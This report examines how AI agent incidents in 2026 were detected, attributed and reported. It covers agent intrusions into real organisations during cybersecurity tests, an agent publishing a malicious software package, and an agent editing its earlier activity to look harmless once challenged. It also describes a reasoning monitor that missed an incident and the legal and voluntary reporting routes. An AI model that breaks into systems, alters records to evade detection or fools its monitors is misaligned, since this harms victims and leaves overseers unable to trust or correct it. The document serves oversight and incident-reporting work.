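An outsider probably objected to the agent's proposed code before the alert. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It could only have done so while the test was still running, so the challenge must have come before the alert or in the hour after it. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure environment.

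AISI nevertheless credits its discovery to the network alert. To the maintainer, this probably looked like an attack by an unknown person. Even a maintainer who wanted to report it would have had no reason to write to a British government institute.

### Victims who noticed nothing

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It began on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the harm to the three victims:

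- At one company, the agent obtained credentials and reached a database that contained several hundred rows of real data.
- At a security company, it used stolen credentials to enter the company's systems. It had obtained them through a malicious software package that it had published online and that 15 real systems ran.
- At a third company, it broke into an application that was reachable from the internet.

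Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected the activity or contacted Anthropic. No complaint had revealed these intrusions in up to three months. But two victims are too few to estimate how often others would notice. Even if each had a 50% chance of noticing, both would miss the intrusion a quarter of the time.

PyPI, the public registry that carried the malicious package, provided one outside check that did work, removing the package automatically after about an hour. Its security system could detect a dangerous package without identifying its author as an AI agent. Anthropic still learned of the incident only when it searched its own records.

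Those records had contained the evidence all along. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had watched some risky tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample can easily miss failures this rare. The three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random tenth of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and only a 10% chance of including the one with the malicious package.

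In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the full search had missed. They included a fourth intrusion, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. Anthropic reports that this much larger scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

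Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the malicious package because the agent kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. The same mistaken account misled both the agent and the monitor, which makes this a common-cause failure. PyPI's system, which could examine only the package, removed it. Anthropic's new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught such behaviour.

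### First observers compared

Where the dates are known, the last column gives the delay from the first harm until the organisation responsible for the agent recognised it.

| Incident | First to notice the harm | First to attribute it to the agent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The customer | The customer | The customer noticed at once |
| Coding agent, April 2026 | The customer | The customer | The customer noticed at once |
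| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's records | 9 days |
| DseWiki, from May 2026 | The wiki's moderator | Outside researchers, unless OpenAI did so in June | Unknown for OpenAI, and over 3 months for the researchers |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | Probably someone outside AISI | AISI | 3 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months |
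| Anthropic's fourth incident, January 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | About 7 months |

People outside the responsible organisation noticed first in five of the nine incidents, if the AISI case counts. The incidents are not a random sample, so this proportion is weak evidence about agents in general. Comparing the second and third columns shows that outsiders identified the agent on their own only when they had been using it or had set out to find agents. In the other cases, the developer or tester had to identify it from its own records.

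The second premise, that someone outside can notice a failure, is therefore much easier to satisfy than the sixth, which requires somebody to trace it to the agent. The third premise also has a gap. Hugging Face shut the intruder out, the moderator deleted pages, the maintainer refused the code and PyPI removed the package. These actions limited the harm, but the responsible organisation did not learn from any of them that its agent had caused it. A developer that waited for complaints would have received few, even though several people were dealing with the damage.

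The most useful outside signal for Anthropic was OpenAI's public account of its own failure. The Hugging Face intrusion led to that announcement, which prompted Anthropic to read logs it already had. Anthropic learned from the announcement what to search for, which none of the victims of its own agents had told it.

Who noticed first also depended on what each side could observe. Hugging Face had a security team, an automated system for sorting alerts and a record of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The wiki had only a volunteer who could delete content. A small business without the logs or the time might well have blamed the same intrusion on an ordinary hacker, or missed it.

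### Agents under test

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI deliberately ran their agents without some of the safeguards in released products, because the tests were meant to measure the models' full capabilities. Anthropic calculates that the safeguards in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of its three main incidents. The rate of attacks on strangers in these tests is therefore a poor guide to the rate to expect from deployed agents.

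Who notices problems first may also change after an agent is released. A company that runs a test can keep a full transcript, and Anthropic needed about a day to find three incidents once it decided to look. When a customer uses the agent, the customer may hold the records or may have refused to share them. Deployed agents also have many more users, and customers will probably report visible damage such as a deleted database, as they did in the two product cases.

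Much less would change for strangers. A website owner whose site has been cluttered by an agent can't tell whether OpenAI is testing the agent or a marketing company is using it. A deployed agent may even be harder to trace, because thousands of businesses could be running the same model.

Internal monitoring may also become weaker. According to Nolan, OpenAI's evaluations found that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. If developers can learn less from an agent's written reasoning, the traces it leaves in other people's systems become more important, though developers would still need to match those traces with a record of what the agent did.

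### Incidents missing from the table

The table includes only incidents that were noticed and traced to an agent. Without the researchers' search, DseWiki would have been known only as a website with a spam problem. The organisations in Anthropic's cases might never have learned of the intrusions if Anthropic had not reviewed them, or might have discovered them later and blamed a human attacker. Many other incidents may have been missed or misattributed in these ways. One person investigating the affected websites told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

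Like the earlier table of delays, this one over-represents incidents that were discovered quickly, so the true average delay is probably longer than the recorded average. A more thorough search after an incident can find only the problems within its scope. Nolan reports that the outside experts who reviewed OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion covered roughly the week of the breach. Their review therefore left out the wiki.

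OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, the first under its new framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In October it disclosed another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of those four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

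These ten cannot simply be added to the nine in the table, because the organisations count different things. OpenAI planned its framework to cover misaligned behaviour in training, testing and deployment, including examples that don't look like ordinary security incidents. Anthropic's four incidents all involve a model gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. DseWiki would not count by that standard, since anyone may edit it. AISI describes one incident but lists 19 separate actions within it.

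The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches its records, and a developer that never searched could report none. Anthropic reported three incidents after its first scan, then raised the total to four after looking at more transcripts. All four had happened before the first scan began.

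## Reporting routes outside the developer's control

Most of what the public knows about the agent incidents of 2026 comes from organisations that chose to talk about them. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report. The policy research group GovAI similarly notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of the incidents through independent research and voluntary disclosures, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

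If a customer reports the missing £40 only to the company that built the shop's agent, that company checks the complaint against its own logs. It then decides whether the agent was at fault and whether anyone else hears about it. Fujitsu was in much the same position with Horizon.

If an outside body also reviews reports, it may accept a justified one that the developer wrongly dismissed. For example, if the developer wrongly dismisses 40% of justified reports and the outside body, which has fewer records, wrongly dismisses 70%, then only 28% are dismissed by both, provided their mistakes are independent. If the outside body just asks the developer and accepts its answer, the share dismissed by both stays at 40%.

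An outside reporting route also helps people who don't know whom to write to. The German wiki's moderator had no reason to contact OpenAI, but might have used a general address for reporting suspected AI activity.

| Route | Who may report | Who reads the report | What becomes public | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Anyone, or in effect only the press | Editors or software | The entry | Nothing |
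| Aggregated individual reporting | Anyone the system affects | Whoever runs the scheme | Depends on the scheme | Action, once the reports meet a set condition |
| Flaw disclosure | Mostly researchers | The developer, and ideally others with the same flaw | Details, ideally after a repair | A repair, if the developer agrees |
| Report required by law | The developer must, and the public sometimes may | A regulator | Often nothing | Depends on the law |

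### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of alleged harms and near harms that involve AI. Anyone can submit an incident, and a leaderboard encourages people to submit more, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the British government tests in which agents acted against real people on the internet. The entry names its editor and lists who allegedly built the agents, who ran them and whom they harmed. It links to the testers' report and three news articles, so a reader can check the summary. A new incident generally needs a published account of this kind, but "variants", which are close repeats of an incident already listed, do not.

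The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor depends on the press even more. Software monitors reputable news outlets, and an AI model summarizes each event and classifies it as an incident or only a hazard. The model classified the event in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* as an incident because the harm had already happened. The entry mentions three victims, although Anthropic later found a fourth.

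Both databases can therefore miss a failure until somebody writes about it. A database built from news reports could not have listed the wiki case during the three months between the moderator's discovery and the Reuters story, and it will probably never list a missing £40 or a batch of discarded CVs.

The entries are also a poor basis for judging any one system. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software, which concerns the police's conduct rather than a particular software error. Adding up such entries gives a rough count of news events. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether the same failure in ten places is one incident or ten.

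The databases are more useful as a list of precedents. A company can read what went wrong elsewhere and search its own logs for the same problem, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face.

### Turning individual reports into an evaluation

Dai and colleagues propose a different kind of scheme, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People report specific experiences with one named system. The organisation running the scheme combines the reports over time into a description of how that system behaves, and acts if the results meet certain conditions. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI.

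Dai and colleagues compare two American schemes outside AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Customers get answers, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in the complaints, even though academics have found such patterns. Staff at the national system for vaccine side effects instead look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and a single report matters mainly as part of that count.

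Even that system can be slow to reveal a pattern if nobody groups the reports in the right way. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination through individual cases, and later analysis showed that the extra risk was largely confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have shown this sooner.

The same approach could reveal a fault in the shop's agent. Suppose customers who pay partly by voucher make up 10% of all customers but file 25% of the reports. They might just complain more readily. If the scheme assumes that they are at most twice as likely to report a given problem, their share of reports could reach

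(0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 18%

without any difference in how the agent treats them. A share of 25% is above that limit. With 100 reports the gap is less than two standard deviations, so it could be chance, but with 400 it is about three and a half. One of Dai and colleagues' earlier projects, on discrimination in lending, similarly builds a limit on differences in reporting rates into its calculations.

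The scheme also has to account for repeated checks. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run on each week's new reports for a year, has a 93% chance of raising at least one. The lending project therefore uses a sequential test, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen level however long the scheme runs.

Some schemes need less statistical analysis. In another project, clinicians wrote notes about mistakes by an AI scribe, which writes up medical appointments. The researchers grouped the notes by subject to look for errors that could endanger patients. A hospital can use such findings to warn its staff and press the scribe's maker to fix it.

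Who runs a reporting scheme affects what it can achieve. The developer knows when each version of the agent went live and can withdraw it, but can also ignore the findings or keep them private. An operator, such as a shop or hospital, can stop using the agent. A charity or regulator can apply pressure in public or in court, but usually has only the information in the reports. An outside body that collects reports and can also demand the developer's logs would avoid much of this trade-off.

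Dai and colleagues admit that the reports may be too biased or too few to use, and that people may try to game the scheme. Funding is also a difficulty. Foundations pay for many outside audits, and some projects have disappeared, including UberCheats, a browser extension for checking Uber's pay. Developers also don't have to act on what an outsider finds. Mozilla asked volunteers to record YouTube recommendations they regretted, and showed that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study had changed its recommendations.

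### Disclosing a flaw

One report is enough for some problems because the person who found them can show anyone how to reproduce them. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed a process for reporting these problems, with a worksheet that outsiders can use to disclose a flaw. Dai and colleagues would include much of this process in their own scheme, but note that flaw disclosure usually deals with one report at a time and doesn't produce an overall evaluation.

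A flaw report may need to reach several companies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a method for getting round one model's safeguards often works on others. They want a way to pass findings to every company that might have to act, including those that build products on the model. They also support legal safe harbours that protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

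This route works well for faults that a researcher can trigger at will, such as an agent obeying instructions hidden in a web page. It works poorly for the shop's timeout, because a researcher can't make the payment system slow.

### What the law requires

Four legal duties cover agents or the models inside them.

| Duty | Who must report | What triggers it | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
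|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
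| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | A critical safety incident, as California defines it | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

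Article 72, the companion to Article 73, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting data on their performance after release. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The high-risk class covers safety parts in certain regulated products and eight areas of use, including education, justice and hiring. The recruiter's CV agent would probably be high-risk, but the shop's refund agent would not. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

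Article 55 can still cover the model inside the shop's agent if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains how to comply. The code's deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the agents' messages on the German wiki fit neither category cleanly.

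California's definition is narrower. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only this last category can apply before anyone comes to harm, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold. An agent's deletion of a customer's database would be unlikely to meet it either.

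New York's law originally set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition.

These laws don't require ordinary users to report, but some may do so. Under SB 53, members of the public as well as developers can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York may well adopt the same arrangement. The AI Act gives people a right to complain to a national authority if they suspect a breach of the Act, but a customer who is missing £40 has no reason to suspect one.

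The deadlines also help little when the developer hasn't noticed an incident. Under Article 73 the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and in California from when the developer discovers it. Even if a 15-day deadline had applied to Anthropic's first three intrusions, it would have started only when the company found them, up to three months later.

### Whether OpenAI reported the wiki

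The sources conflict on whether OpenAI filed an EU report about the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who was asked about the wiki on 7 September and said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the wiki.

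Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI may have sent something about the wiki that did not count as a formal report. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents. Accounts saying that OpenAI had sent the Commission a report on the wiki may therefore be mistaken.

The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used it for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, and adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates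 AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

European regulators can now request information directly from AI developers. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, says the Office sent requests to both companies because it found their voluntary disclosures about the summer's intrusions insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to those cases.

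The Office can also run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, without having to disclose those decisions. The Office also has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

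### Aviation and cars

NASA collects confidential reports about aviation safety incidents on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying in the United States. A pilot who might get into trouble for a mistake can therefore report it to an agency that doesn't issue pilots' licences. According to Bommasani and colleagues, American aviation reporting also offers limited immunity from enforcement to encourage people to come forward.

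These protections would matter less to a customer complaining about an agent, who has done nothing wrong. They would matter more to an engineer at an AI company who has noticed agents exchanging messages during a test, or to an operator who gave an agent too much access. A pilot also knows which aircraft was involved, whereas many people harmed by agents don't know an agent was involved.

The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, takes complaints from any car owner and publishes them. The Wisconsin trooper could not have found the ignition-switch complaints if owners had sent them only to General Motors. The regulator could also investigate the manufacturer, a power that neither AI incident database has.

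An AI scheme could combine the two approaches by publishing the facts of each case and keeping the reporter's identity confidential. It would still need more than NHTSA's single screener to read the reports.

### Cost, legal exposure and near misses

Most of the cost of a public reporting scheme comes from reading and investigating reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running its mandatory reporting system would cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits probably far exceed that, because early warnings can prevent expensive attacks, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. They suggest asking for more paperwork only when an incident is more serious, and combining overlapping schemes so that people don't have to report the same event several times.

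A wide duty to report could also make serious cases harder to find, much as accurate but minor security reports nearly overwhelmed curl's volunteers. The argument for collecting minor reports anyway is that harms that look trivial one at a time can add up, as the shop's missing refunds did. A sensible compromise would require a full report for serious harm and a one-line entry for anything else, and software could count and group the one-line entries.

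Developers have another reason to stay quiet, since a candid report may help somebody sue them. GovAI recommends trials of safe harbours for companies that report early, but a company could then report an incident mainly to avoid liability for it. A narrower safe harbour would reduce that risk. It would prevent regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them act on what they find elsewhere. Legal protection alone may not be enough, because studies of vaccine reactions have found that compliance can be poor even where the law requires reports.

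It is hard to collect good evidence while protecting privacy, because the record of an agent's task may contain a customer's emails, health details or passwords. Sidhu and colleagues warn that researchers have recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data. One answer is for the initial report to identify the task but leave out the conversation. The developer would have to preserve the record, and an investigator would ask for it only if the case justified the intrusion.

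The most serious weakness of the current laws is that they mostly ignore near misses, failures that could have caused harm but didn't. Under the EU's definition, a failed attempt to get malicious code past an open-source maintainer, like the one in the British tests, would not be a serious incident. Yet we can learn as much about the agent from it as from a successful attack, and a less careful maintainer may accept the code next time.

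GovAI wants the law to cover near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and to require independent investigations of the most serious ones. Lawmakers could largely avoid the usual objection, that near misses have no clear threshold, by listing specific events, such as an agent entering a system without permission, using a false identity or altering a log. The list would omit events its drafters had not anticipated, so it would work best alongside a voluntary reporting route for everything else.

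### What a report must contain

A report is useful for attribution if it lets someone find the right task in the developer's logs. This requires five things, and the person affected rarely has all of them.

| Item | What the shop's customer can supply | What a supplier who received a mistaken order can supply | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The website and chat window | The account, email address or network address behind the order | The agent's name and the model it runs on |
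| Version | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | The model, prompt and tools in use at the time |
| Time | When the chat took place | When the order arrived, with the time zone | The log entries for that time |
| Task record | A copy of the chat and the order number | The order and any messages | The full sequence of the agent's actions |
| Effect | A bank statement without the refund | An invoice for goods that nobody wanted | Any other cases with the same pattern |

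The time is often the most useful detail an outsider can give. If an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day, a report that gives only the date could refer to any of them, while one that gives the minute narrows the search to about 70. If the report also names the supplier, and one task in a thousand involves that supplier, the date narrows the search to about 100 tasks and the minute usually identifies the right one. The developer can then look up the version, if it has kept a record of which version each customer had and when.

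Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a reporting form that developers, users and third parties could all use. It lets people mark a date as known, estimated or unknown. It also asks them to describe what the system did separately from what they think caused it, since a customer who correctly reports missing money may be wrong about the cause. Follow-up reports can add details to the same case.

But the form appears to require the model's name and version, without the "unknown" box it has for dates. The wiki's moderator could not have filled in either. A form for strangers should accept a network address or an account name instead, and let an investigator identify the model.

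Investigators will often need developers' help to trace an agent's actions to their source. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to do this. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of eleven developers and found that only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's, explicitly provide for such tracing.

Evidence of the effect should come from outside the agent's records, and the task record must be kept until somebody asks for it. If a report arrives before the developer has deleted its logs, a regulator with the power to do so could immediately order the developer to keep the logs for the hour the report concerns. This would be a small burden even if the complaint turned out to be mistaken.
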